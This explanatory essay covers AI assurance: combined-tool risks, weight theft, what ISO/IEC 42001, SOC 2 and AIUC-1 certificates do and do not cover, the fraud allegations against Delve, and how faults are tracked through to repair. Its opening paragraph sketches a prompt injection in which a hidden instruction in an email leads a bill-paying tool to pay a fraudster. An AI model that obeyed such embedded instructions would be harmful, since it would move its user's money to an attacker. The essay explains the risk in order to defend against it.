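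AI tools that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. Suppose one tool summarises emails, another pays bills when its user tells it to, and each passes its own tests. If someone connects them, a fraudster can send an email with a hidden instruction to pay him, and the second tool may treat the summary as a request from its user. Conversely, good controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

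Finally, an assessor may check the product but not the systems behind it. A chatbot might have strong passwords and careful monitoring while its weights sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the report describes. Brundage and colleagues say at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

Their remedy is to audit the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This makes sense for frontier developers, but a council buying one chatbot can't pay for it and mostly needs to know about the version it will use. The council can still ask the assessor to list the assumptions behind the findings.

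### How to read a certificate

A certificate reduces an assessment to a page or a logo, which makes errors of scope easy. Desai warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Before relying on a certificate, a customer should find out:

- which company, product and offices it covers
- which standard the assessor used, and which version
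- the dates it covers
- who issued it, and who checks the issuer
- what problems the assessor found and what the assessor left out

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Outside bodies certify organisations against it, and accreditors check those bodies. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports on one recently accredited certifier. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, and Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't target the behaviour of AI agents. A company could be certified even if its chatbot disclosed people's addresses, as long as it had proper procedures for finding and handling such faults.

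A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on an organisation's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and only licensed independent accountants may apply them, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). Every report covers security, but the organisation chooses whether to add other subjects, including privacy. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date. A "Type 2" report also tests whether they worked over a period of months, so it is the better choice for checking a supplier's promise to delete chats after 30 days. Many reports exclude the supplier's own suppliers, which could include the company whose model the chatbot runs on.

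The criteria may soon change. The AICPA is taking comments on proposed new ones until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The AICPA has also proposed new rules for how a report describes the system, as reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced an offering that combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Desai explains that it adds technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. Fieldguide (2026), which holds the certificate, says the certification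 covers data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and error prevention.

This comes much closer than the other two to testing for harm. KPMG (2026) says one of its products went through more than 900 technical tests for AIUC-1, including tests for invented facts and hidden malicious instructions. That number is useful but not huge. A product that passed 900 tests of one kind, chosen at random from ordinary use, could still fail about once in 300 uses. KPMG's tests were divided among several kinds of fault, so they provide less evidence about each kind.

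Oversight of the auditors is also weaker. Zeltser points out that AIUC itself accredits the auditors who apply its standard. Desai calls the joint offering promising, but she runs Schellman, which Fieldguide describes as the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor.

| | Data | Privacy | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has procedures for managing data, but a particular dataset may still be poor | It has procedures for considering people's privacy, but may still hold chats it promised to delete | It has procedures for assessing harm, but the model may still behave badly |
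| SOC 2 report | Very little about training data | Controls protect stored data; deletion may be out of scope | Almost nothing about the model's answers |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Quality of training data isn't on Fieldguide's list | The agent passed data protection checks, but the company may have collected the data improperly | The agent passed certain tests, but may fail in other ways |

None of the three would tell a customer whether a developer's training data contains medical records.

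### The allegations against Delve

Reading a report carefully doesn't help much if the assessor never did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup valued at $300 million that uses AI to prepare companies for SOC 2 and similar assessments, of faking those assessments. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver alleges that the company produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms approved these conclusions without question. DeepDelver is a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

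Delve denies the accusations, which remain unproven. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The founders called the posts a smear campaign that relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Y Combinator, which had backed the startup, removed it from its directory, a move one founder described as "parting ways".

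The consultancy blog Development Corporate reports that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors. This alone doesn't prove that the reports were dishonest, because honest SOC 2 reports also share a lot of standard wording. Identical text would be much harder to explain in the passages where an auditor describes one company's controls and how they performed. Drafts showing that the conclusions were written before the tests were done would be even stronger evidence.

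A customer can make some of these checks before a scandal. It can phone the audit firm, ask on which dates the auditor tested the controls and how many cases it sampled, and compare the report with another by the same firm. It should also ask who introduced the auditor. An audit firm that gets most of its clients through one software company has a reason to keep that company happy, even if every accusation against Delve is false. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may face legal liability themselves. The Tech notes that some of Delve's clients handle Americans' health data.

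### From a finding to a repair

Under Kim and colleagues' process, the assessor checks at the next assessment whether the organisation followed the previous recommendations. If it didn't, the assessor finds out what prevented it and revises the advice. Two of the six experts wanted the organisation to commit to improving, since an assessor can't force it to. However, the organisation shouldn't leave serious faults until the next assessment. Each needs a named manager and a deadline, as the findings of an internal audit do.

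The company and the assessor can keep a shared list of findings. Each entry should describe how to reproduce the fault, what the company is doing to protect people in the meantime, what it changed and how the retest went. Only the assessor should be able to mark a fault as repaired. If the company decides not to repair a fault, the entry should give the reason and the name of whoever decided.

The retest should include new examples, because engineers may have fixed only the ones in the report. It also needs enough examples to show that errors are now rare. Suppose a charity got seven wrong answers in 20 tries from the council's chatbot, and none in 20 after the repair. The chatbot has clearly improved, but it could still be wrong almost 14% of the time. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would again take about 300 tries without a mistake. Someone should also rerun the older tests, since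 a repair can break something that used to work.

Developers will dispute some findings. Desai says the assessor must then be able to defend the evidence, and the developer has to decide whether to run more tests, fix the problem or limit the release. At companies that signed the September accord, a board committee oversees the response.

The contract should specify what happens if the company misses a deadline. The assessor might first tell a senior executive, then the board committee two weeks later. If nothing changes, the assessor could withdraw the favourable conclusion and notify everyone who received the report. A confidentiality agreement could prevent such disclosure, so it needs an exception for unrepaired faults that put people in danger, and it should name the regulators the assessor may contact.

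If strangers have been able to get patients' letters out of a chatbot, the company can't wait until the problem is fixed to tell those who need to know. Under the GDPR, it normally has 72 hours from discovering a breach of personal data to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the patients is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay.
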